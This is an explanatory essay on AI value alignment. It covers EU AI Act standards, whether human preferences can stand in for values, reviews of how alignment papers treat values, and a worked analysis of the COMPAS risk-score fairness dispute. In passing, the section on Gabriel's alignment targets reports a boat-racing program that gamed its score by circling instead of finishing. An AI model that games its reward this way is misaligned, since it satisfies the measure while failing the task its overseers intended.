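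The standards are late. They were originally due in April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. Lawmakers have postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the amending regulation, they cite the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

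CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard most directly relevant to rights is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment as a draft in May 2026. It sets out how a company should identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft requires the company to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements.

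A value can therefore pass from the treaty to a right in the Charter, a requirement in the Act and a procedure in a standard, and the company may still have to decide how much harm to accept. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), European standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions. They have a good reason, since an unelected technical committee that fixed an acceptable rate of discrimination would be making a political decision. But the company is unelected too, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that legislatures and courts should normally make such decisions. A company also has an interest in the result, because it weighs other people's rights against its own profits. Two companies may accept different levels of harm, although all applicants have the same rights.

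The Commission has some power to correct this. It can write its own specifications if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", under the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 41*. But the pressure to finish the standards has reduced the chances to object to them. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version.

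### Who decides, and who can object

Suppose two cities use AI to allocate social housing. In one, a team of experts chooses the priorities, and families receive only a result. In the other, the elected council debates and publishes the priorities, and families receive reasons and can appeal. A lawyer would have grounds to prefer the second system even if the experts had chosen slightly better priorities. A family denied housing there can see that people with the authority to decide did so under rules that apply to everyone, and it can challenge a mistake.

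The lawyer's strongest point is that when people disagree about values, it matters who settles the disagreement and whether those affected can contest the decision, as well as whether the answer is right. Appeals can also help get the answer right. No team can be sure in advance that it has thought of everything, and an appeal may reveal that the priorities overlook families with a disabled child.

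But a fair procedure also needs limits, since the flatmate app's users would have voted for the race filter. Lawyers find those limits in rights, but judges have to interpret the rights, which again raises Bauer's question about judges' authority. The usual defence of that authority is that judges publish their reasons and lawmakers can change the law. However, EU governments can change Article 2 only if they all agree.

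The ability to object also depends on how engineers build the system. A job applicant ranked 400th cannot challenge the ranking if she never learns that software produced it, and a court cannot judge whether her treatment was proportionate if the company kept no record of why it accepted the risk.

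## Whether preferences can stand in for values, and whether values can be measured

Rights limit what an AI system may do to people, but within those limits developers must still decide what it should aim at. Many engineers have it aim at what people prefer, much as an economist would. Philosophers, anthropologists and many psychologists object that a preference is at best evidence of what someone values. This is the main disagreement between the disciplines, and it is easy to miss because "doing what people want" can mean either satisfying their preferences or serving their values.

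*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might follow. Suppose a user of the video service says at midnight, "Play something short."

- If the service follows his instructions, it plays the shortest clip it has, four seconds of a door closing.
- If it follows his expressed intentions, it plays a ten-minute comedy sketch, because that is the sort of thing he meant.
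- If it follows his revealed preferences, it lines up two hours of clips, because that is how long he usually watches after asking for something short.
- If it follows his informed preferences, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, it plays one sketch and stops. He has forgotten that he has a train to catch at six.
- If it follows his interests, it stops after one sketch even on nights when he remembers the train and would still rather watch until two.
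- If it follows values, which for Gabriel means doing what it morally ought to do, it also refuses to play a short clip that somebody filmed through a neighbour's window, though watching it would cost him no sleep.

Each step corrects a fault in the one before, and most require more judgement from developers. Literal instructions easily go wrong. A program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. To serve informed preferences, developers must decide which of the choices they observe are mistakes and correct for them. Even a well-informed person can want to hurt someone. People disagree less about interests, since almost everyone would include health, shelter and education, but stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong.

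Gabriel prefers the last option, partly because a moral principle can combine the others. For example, a system might follow its user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. He adds that in practice a system can only follow people's beliefs about value, not value itself. So even this option starts from held values, and somebody has to choose whose values to use.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes "an emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment. Developers may not yet be acting on this view. IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, wrote in July that developers of most widely used AI systems still assume a system that matches people's preferences also matches their values. But IEAI took this claim from a 2024 paper, so it is not new evidence of what companies do.

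### What two reviews of the field found

Smart and colleagues made the most detailed count of how alignment researchers treat values. They used a database to find 576 papers, published from 2016 to 2024, that cited four influential ones. They sorted these by number of citations and dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as fixed or changing. The table gives the main results, with two measures of how well the readers agreed.

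| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Names no group whose values it follows | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Describes values thinly, without their social setting | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
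| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if two readers agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree. If each reader answered "no definition" for 80% of the papers at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the papers on average. Agreement of 75% is only 7 points better than that, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 7 ÷ 32, or about 0.22.

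The readers often disagreed about whether a paper says what values are. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their published figures for the individual questions average about 70%. They discussed some of their disagreements and left others unresolved, and they say they do not claim to have made an objective survey. The basic finding probably still holds, because even if every disputed paper did define values, about two-thirds of the 94 papers would not. The readers agreed more on the questions about preferences and measurability.

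The 82% figure has a different weakness. The search started from papers on learning from human feedback, so it was bound to find many that rely on preferences.

Some of the questions are also hard to answer without taking sides. Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory of ten basic values ultimately monistic because, they say, people resolve conflicts between the values by ranking them. Many pluralists would reply that a person can rank honesty above politeness without thinking they are the same kind of thing. The readers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist.

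McKinlay and colleagues got a rather different result. Most of the 172 papers they reviewed took their idea of values from Schwartz. The difference probably comes from how they chose the papers. They searched a database for papers on value alignment up to November 2023 and kept those that both tried to define value alignment and discussed its difficulties, which would have excluded many of the papers that Smart and colleagues counted. The review also depends on the judgement of a single coder, who read 85 of the papers in full and only the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the rest.

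One sample therefore over-represents researchers whose methods learn from preferences, and the other those who define their terms. Yet both teams found authors using "values" and "preferences" interchangeably, which makes that finding more trustworthy than any of the percentages. Estimating a percentage for the whole field would require a random sample of all published alignment papers. The people reading them should include some with no stake in the argument, and all should practise on sample papers until their judgements agree.

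McKinlay and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish values, goals and preferences. Values are general and abstract, people form goals by applying their values to a situation, and their preferences are how they rank the options based on those values and goals. On this account, a developer who infers values from preferences is inferring one of the causes from its effect.

### What a preference score leaves out

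Suppose developers ask 100 people to compare two replies to a woman wondering whether to move her father into a care home. Reply A focuses on her need for rest, and reply B focuses on what she owes him. Sixty people choose A. Under the formula that reward models usually use, A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, which is about 0.41.

Perhaps 60 of the people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B, because they disagree on principle about what children owe their parents. Or perhaps all 100 find the replies about equally good, lean slightly towards A, and pick it six times in ten. The fitted difference is 0.41 in both cases. But if the system learns to give reply A, 40 people in the first case get advice they think is wrong, while in the second case hardly anyone minds.

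Developers could tell these cases apart by asking the same people again a week later. If people are split on principle, everyone will repeat their choice. If everyone is mildly inclined to A, choosing it 60% of the time, a person will make the same choice twice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Nobody collected this information, although doing so would be cheap.

The arithmetic can also settle disagreements by a rule that no one on the team chose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that training a system on many people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives a reply one point for every reply they rank below it. Suppose the developers add a reply C, and 60 people rank the replies A, B, C while 40 rank them B, C, A. Then A earns 60 × 2 = 120 points, B earns 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 =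 140, and C earns 40. The system learns to favour B, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. B may be a good compromise, but developers should choose the voting rule deliberately and disclose it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. One person may choose reply A because the daughter is exhausted, and another because the father would be safer in a home. If the next question comes from an exhausted daughter whose father is safe where he is, these two people may choose different replies. A system that has learned only their earlier choices cannot predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system needs to learn about those to handle unfamiliar cases as people would wish.

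Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a single utility function requires a complete ranking of options. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. Philosophers argue about whether such options are truly incomparable. For a developer, it matters more whether people actually have gaps in their preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which they do.

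Preferences change, too. A person may come to want something different after learning more or thinking harder, and a system could reasonably follow the later preference. But people also get used to bad conditions. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may more easily accept going without. A system that serves their preferences will give them little because they ask for little. A system may also change what its users want, for instance by feeding a habit, and then succeed by satisfying the new preference. Somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable, and they can't do so from the preferences alone.

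Finally, people's answers depend on the question they are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. Developers who count this as a vote on whether the chatbot should do so are using an answer about enjoyment to settle a question of law and fairness.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for collecting preferences. In narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can work well. They also point out that the people who label replies for AI companies are usually answering a question such as "Which of these is more helpful?" Their choices are then evidence about a standard, helpfulness, but give little evidence of what the labellers want for themselves. On this view, developers already train systems to meet standards but describe it as matching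 preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the people affected agree openly on what a good assistant does. They present their paper as a broad review, not a decisive proof of any one thesis. Its argument is more convincing for general assistants, which meet many unfamiliar cases, than for a shopping tool.

The objection is to what developers usually put into the number, not to using numbers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could encode any of Gabriel's six targets, although it may be an awkward way to express norms. For example, developers could reward the video service for minutes watched, or for stopping at the time its user chose the day before.

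### What preferences have in their favour

Developers can observe what people choose and have plenty of data on it, whereas claims about what a person "really" values are much harder to check. Gabriel grants that relying on observed choices could help a system react sensibly in real time, and that economists have studied the method thoroughly.

Preferences are harder to observe than they seem, though, because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. A man who loses a game of chess may have been trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. We infer the first because we assume that people are roughly rational, but his moves don't prove that assumption. Choices also provide little evidence about what people prefer in situations they seldom face, such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

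A better argument for relying on preferences is that it respects people's own judgement. If developers override a user's choices to serve what they think she truly values, they replace her judgement with theirs. A man who spends his savings on a sailing boat may fully understand his choice. The argument is strong when a choice mainly affects the person making it, but much weaker when the choice harms other people, as it would if the flatmate app let its users filter by race.

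But it gives no reason to prefer clicks to other signs of what a person wants. If the video user says at noon that he wants to stop at eleven, and at midnight asks for another clip, both are his own judgements. The "as if" defence of economic theory does not help here, because it concerns predicting his behaviour, while the service has to decide which wish to follow. Defenders and critics of using preferences could agree on all the facts about him and still disagree about which one it should be.

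An experiment could narrow the disagreement. The company could invite a random half of its users to set a stopping time, and after three months ask whether they want to keep it. If most do, their late-night clicks were a poor guide to what they wanted on reflection. If most have switched it off and don't regret it, the wish they expressed at noon was weaker than it sounded. A study that McKinlay and colleagues describe already hints that choices and statements differ. Researchers estimated how people ranked their values, and adding people's choices to their stated reasons improved the estimates only a little. This might mean that the values people report are not quite the ones that drive their choices.

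Other researchers think they can avoid the question. Smart and colleagues quote the line "No need to solve human values" from a paper on controlling very capable systems. If the aim is only a system that carries out tasks as its user meant them, developers do not have to say what is good. This is a reasonable division of labour for averting a catastrophe, but it is not enough for a consumer product, because someone has to decide which tasks the system will refuse and what it does without instructions from the user.

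### Asking people about values directly

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect values instead of preferences. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they defined values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense, because it reflects what the person cares about in friendship.

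They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests a chatbot might get, including one from a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy and one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when replying, and summarized their answers on a "values card". One card about the girl focused on helping her find people with more life experience, and another on letting her decide without anyone imposing an agenda. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

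To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from living by one value to living by another. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly.

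About 89% of participants said the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Klingefjord and colleagues also had similar groups use an existing method, in which people vote on short statements. Their own method did better on every question about legitimacy that they report. One statement from the voting method was "The AI should be fun", which gives a system little guidance on how to respond to a frightened teenager. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had marked these women as experts.

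These results suggest that ordinary people can describe their values in enough detail to guide a chatbot, and that they recognise the description as theirs. The evidence that one value is wiser than another is weaker. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and participants may have been responding to the writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and could test for it by also showing stories in which the same person changes values in the opposite direction. If participants approve of those as well, the arrows are poor evidence of which value is wiser.

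The method also keeps more of the preference approach than its name suggests. People still choose between two things, and a formula still turns their choices into a ranking, but they now compare reasons for an answer, with a story to explain the difference, instead of finished answers. That may be an improvement, but when the paper appeared, the team had not yet tested a model trained on the graph. A fair trial would train one model on the graph and another on ordinary comparisons, then ask people who took part in neither which model's advice they still agreed with a month after following it.

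### What it takes to measure a value

Nine in ten of the papers that Smart and colleagues read treat values as measurable. A good measure must be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when somebody else uses it. It must also have construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Hat size is reliable, since two people with a tape measure will nearly always agree on it, but it is not a valid measure of intelligence.

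Reliability is the easier of the two to check. A project on how people talk about automation checked it for values, and Pretnar Žagar reports the outcome in *Agree to Disagree*, on the University of Helsinki's website. The team took 140 parliamentary speeches, 20 from each of seven collections in different languages, and kept only the sentences that mentioned AI. The annotators worked alone and gave each text up to three labels from a list of 67 values, such as accessibility and wisdom. They could also answer "none" or ask for more context. The researchers wanted to use these labels as the correct answers when testing a computer.

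Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator, so the test of agreement covers just those 40 speeches. Agreement was poor on every measure but one. The exception was a kappa above 0.2 for the Finnish speeches, which the project counted as fair. By that standard, Smart and colleagues' readers also reached fair agreement on whether a paper defines values.

Pretnar Žagar offers four explanations. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three of the 67 values, though this matters less than it seems because annotators don't choose at random and the scores gave credit for partial matches. Some values, such as compassion and empathy, are close in meaning. One annotator abstained on seven of the 20 texts, and another labelled most of those seven. The annotators also disagreed about whose values to record. In one speech about driverless cars, a British politician who hates driving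 asked colleagues who enjoy it to consider people like her. An annotator could record her wish for convenience or the other members' worries about safety. Both sides could also claim independence, since a driverless car can threaten one person's independence while giving another person more.

The last two problems come from the instructions, not from the values themselves. The team could repeat the exercise with ten broader values, a rule that only the speaker's own values count, and a rule about when to abstain. If agreement rose sharply, the original list and instructions had caused the low agreement. If it stayed low, short political texts may not reveal the speaker's values. Even that would not show that values are unmeasurable, because people answer a questionnaire about their own values, while an annotator has to guess someone else's from a few sentences.

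Validity is harder to establish. Researchers usually check whether a score correlates with the things it should, and not with things it shouldn't. Schwartz's questionnaire has passed some tests of the first kind, since its scores correlate with how people vote. Developers who call a reward score a measure of human values would need evidence of both kinds. They could check that people still endorse high-scoring replies after thinking them over, and that replies don't score higher merely for being longer or more flattering. Without such checks, the score may reliably measure only which reply the labellers picked.

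Even a valid measure of an abstract value may not tell a system what to do. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, support using Schwartz's theory in AI but warn that his values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour. They imagine a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both for the community's sake. A questionnaire could correctly give them identical scores for concern about others. To predict which side each will take, a researcher would have to ask something more specific, such as how much pollution they would accept for 500 jobs, and the answers may not apply to another factory.

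The same difficulty affects tests of whether a system is aligned. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers usually invent their own test scenarios or reuse their earlier ones, and rarely test systems with people. In one scenario, a program has to learn to put a bag of rubbish in the bin instead of throwing it in another agent's path. Passing the test shows that the program learned the behaviour its designers wanted. But hardly anyone would defend throwing the bag, so the test cannot show how the program would handle a choice on which decent people disagree. A harder test would use cases such as the care home, and its designers would have to say beforehand which answers they would accept and who they had learned this from.

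## A worked case: the dispute over whether a risk score was fair

Decent people also disagree about what makes a prediction fair. Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica called one of these tools, COMPAS, biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, denied this. The dispute is a well-documented case of people using the word "fair" in several senses, and researchers are still writing about it ten years later.

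### What each side found

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low" risk. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the county's scores with public records of later arrests, counting any score above 4 as a prediction of a new arrest within two years.

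| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had received a higher score. For white defendants, it was 349 of 1,488 (23%). Statisticians call this share the false positive rate. The miss rate, which is the share of defendants with a new arrest who had received a low score, was higher for white defendants (48%) than for black defendants (28%).

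Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, looked instead at the tool's precision, the share of people with a higher score who had a new arrest. It was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Since these figures are nearly equal, a judge can read a higher score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. On this basis equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. A rejoinder by other researchers, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics.

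*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in selecting cases by date, which raised the overall share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive rates, because these depend only on people with no new arrest. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

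### Why the tool could not satisfy both

Chouldechova also proved that ProPublica's and Northpointe's demands conflict whenever one group has more new arrests than the other. In an invented example, a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in each of two groups of 600 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest (base rate) | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 195 | 117 |
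| Missed | 105 | 63 |
| No new arrest | 300 | 420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 130 | 78 |
| False positive rate | 130 ÷ 300 = 43% | 78 ÷ 420 = 19% |

Group A has more people to flag correctly. At 60% precision, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones, so it also has more wrong flags, and these fall on a smaller number of people with no new arrest. Chouldechova's formula, in which p is the base rate, gives the same result:

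false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.43, and for group B 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.19. If the precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, only the base rate can make the results differ. In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The developers could change the tool, but that would make something else unequal. If they gave group B the same error rates as group A, the tool would wrongly flag 182 of the 420 people in group B who have no new arrest. Only 117 of the 299 people flagged in group B (39%) would then have a new arrest, compared with 60% in group A. Or they could keep the precision at 60% and flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate fell to 19%. The tool would then miss 72% of the people in group A who have a new arrest.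 Chouldechova found that a similar change to COMPAS would raise the miss rate for black defendants to about 70%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- A score is calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 60% risk, 60% have a new arrest.
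- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. COMPAS was far from perfect. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, only 61% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. The proof also covers risk estimates people make without a computer, so a court could not avoid the conflict by dropping the software.

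### What people meant by "fair"

Both sides could say they wanted to treat like cases alike. ProPublica considered two people alike if they later behaved the same way, so black and white defendants who did not reoffend should have had the same chance of a low score. Northpointe considered two people alike if the evidence available beforehand suggested the same risk.

*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes legislators who required risk scores because they hoped software would be free of judges' prejudices. Some judges distrusted that idea. One told the ethnographer Angèle Christin that two courts might decide the same case differently and that this could still be justice.

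A defendant may care most about due process, the legal requirement that the government follow a fair procedure before it takes away something such as a person's liberty. Mulligan and colleagues say this includes seeing the data and reasoning behind a decision and having a chance to correct them. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe kept its calculations secret and that defendants could rarely find out the basis for their scores. If the two groups had had equal base rates, COMPAS might have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe and still have been unfair in this sense.

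US discrimination law adds two meanings. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the policy serves a legitimate need that a less harmful one could not meet. A lender who refuses everyone in certain postcodes may cause disparate impact without asking about race. The statutes that Mulligan and colleagues describe cover areas such as jobs, housing and credit, not bail, but the same distinction applies to possible changes to COMPAS. A higher cut-off for black defendants would reduce the unequal impact, but a black and a white defendant with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race.

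Employment regulators test for unequal impact with the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence against an employer. In Broward County, 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants received a low score, a ratio of 63%, so COMPAS would fail if a low score counted as being selected. The rule suits hiring partly because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes error rates hard to calculate. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are difficult to justify for predicting re-arrest. Equal rates can also hide absurd decisions, as in a system Mulligan and colleagues imagine that accepts 80% of men on their merits and 80% of women by lottery.

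Philosophers disagree about fairness too. A utilitarian would add up the good and harm a score does, and might accept unequal error rates if they led to less harm overall. John Rawls would ask which rule people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Luck egalitarians think people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, such as growing up where the police make many arrests. Elizabeth Anderson replies that the aim should be to end oppression, not to cancel out luck.

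Anderson's reply points to policing as a whole. COMPAS predicts arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If officers watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black residents will have more arrests for the same conduct, and an accurate score will pass that difference on to the courts. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that black defendants in the COMPAS data had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violent crime. These figures fit the paper's theory that heavy surveillance inflates scores, but the paper offers them as an illustration, not as proof of the cause.

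### What counted as the algorithm

People also disagreed about what they were judging. Computer scientists use "algorithm" to mean a well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, which here is Northpointe's formula. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses the word for the whole process of people using a computer to do something, including the decisions those people make. Someone could consistently call the algorithm fair in the first sense and unfair in the second.

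Even the name COMPAS was ambiguous. The tool has a 137-item questionnaire, and a 2018 article in *Science Advances* described the risk model as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of the items record a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

The formula also doesn't determine which scores count as high. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high. When it counted only scores above 7, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. People also decide how to use the tool. Christin found probation officers who changed the information they entered until the tool gave the score they thought was right. A county might use low scores to release people without a hearing, or high scores to detain them without one, and the second is much more dangerous for the defendant.

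Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concludes that the debate about making algorithms fair "misses the mark", because their statistical properties have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people. The strength of that relationship depends on how closely officials follow the score. Suppose that every higher score leads to 30 days in jail and every low score to none. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants would then spend an average of 30 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 6.6 days longer in jail than white defendants. If judges often ignore the score, its error rates are a much poorer guide to who goes to jail.

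### How much of the quarrel was verbal

Chalmers's test requires us to restate the two claims without the words "fair" and "biased". ProPublica claims that, among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS gave higher scores to a larger share of black defendants than white defendants. Northpointe claims that black and white defendants with higher scores had new arrests at about the same rate. Both claims are true, and ProPublica had published the figures for both, so better data could not have settled which side had described the tool correctly.

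But the ban leaves a real disagreement about which kind of equality courts should put first. Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to want scores with equal meaning. If the same score meant a higher risk for one race, judges would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to race. Some philosophers go further and argue that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. In one example, everyone in one room has a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone in another has a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. The best prediction is heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Everyone in the first room whose coin lands tails is then a false positive, and nobody in the second room is, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0% even though the predictor gets the odds right for every coin.

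Unlike the people with bad coins in that example, black defendants may have high scores partly because of an injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both have unequal error rates across racial groups but seem morally different, and concludes that statistical criteria cannot capture the difference. It also discusses the view that relying on evidence shaped by an earlier wrong makes that wrong worse. These arguments support ProPublica's suspicion of the score, but they do not show that equalising error rates would solve the problem. A court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly detaining more white people, which would help no black defendant. The maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is a reason to reduce false positives in both groups, whether or not the rates are equal.

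*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a measure according to the use. Equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where a false positive can lock up someone who would not have offended. Equal miss rates may matter more for a screening test that leads to a second look. Calibration matters most for a medical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This sensible advice favours ProPublica's measure for pre-trial detention. But some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there a wrongly low score may harm people by denying them that help. A tool used for both purposes may therefore need a different fairness measure for each.

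### Research since 2025

Later work has mostly extended the incompatibility result rather than overturned it. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the problem to debates about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares the two groups in one respect, so if the groups' data differ at all, they will differ on some further criterion. This gives auditors a reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness. But a difference between groups is not always an injustice, so "fairness" has a stricter meaning in the theorem than most people would give it.

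Others try to satisfy the conflicting criteria approximately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models met the criteria with only small disparities. How small the disparities can be depends on the base rates. With Broward County's base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with a miss rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 33% in both groups would have a precision of 67% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants. The theorem does not determine whether that 11-point gap is acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

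Making a tool fairer by one measure may also reduce its accuracy less than people assume. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) re-analyses the COMPAS data and finds that fairness constraints do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. This is consistent with the incompatibility result, which concerns conflicts between measures of fairness, not between fairness and accuracy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide conflicts between measures, and reports several for each of its own tests.

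Base rates can also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that people respond to penalties. An authority could first equalise the error rates and then adjust the penalties until both groups break the rules equally often, which would remove the conflict between the measures. But members of one group might then pay a larger fine than members of the other for the same classification. If the groups were races, that would be a new form of unequal treatment. *What’s Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) proposes removing the inequalities that make base rates differ. That could take decades, and courts will have to choose between the measures in the meantime.

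## What goes wrong in joint projects, and whether words or power are to blame

ProPublica and Northpointe were opponents who meant different things by "fair", but colleagues who want the same project to succeed also misunderstand each other. Several research teams have studied this by interviewing such colleagues or examining their own collaborations. None of the main studies interviewed more than 26 people, and all rely on what people remember and choose to tell, so they are good evidence of how misunderstandings arise, but not of how often. They also concern "ethics" or "fairness" far more often than "value". People who disagree about what is ethical are usually disagreeing about justified values, so the findings probably apply to "value" as well, but the studies did not test this.

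### Two consortia that had to include ethicists

The most detailed account, from 2026, covers two large American consortia (groups of institutions) that receive federal money to develop AI for medicine and health. The researchers chose these consortia because their funding required work on ethics. They read funding calls and other project documents, then interviewed 17 people for about an hour each. Eight had expertise in ethics and five in computing.

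One funding call asked for "ethically sourced" data. An ethicist told the researchers that the funder had added the phrase and that nobody knew what it meant. A team could read it narrowly, as requiring permission before collecting data, or broadly, as covering what happens to patients once hospitals use the resulting software.

People also disagreed about what counted as ethics work. According to one interviewee, some data scientists said they were doing ethics when they removed bias from an algorithm. A bioethicist wanted to ask how the project had collected its data, who had a say in that, whom the data represented, and how the software would affect different groups. Suppose a diabetes dataset includes few patients from rural clinics. A data scientist might adjust the algorithm until it makes errors equally often for rural and urban patients. That may be worth doing, but an ethicist might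 still ask why so few rural clinics took part and whether their patients wanted the software at all.

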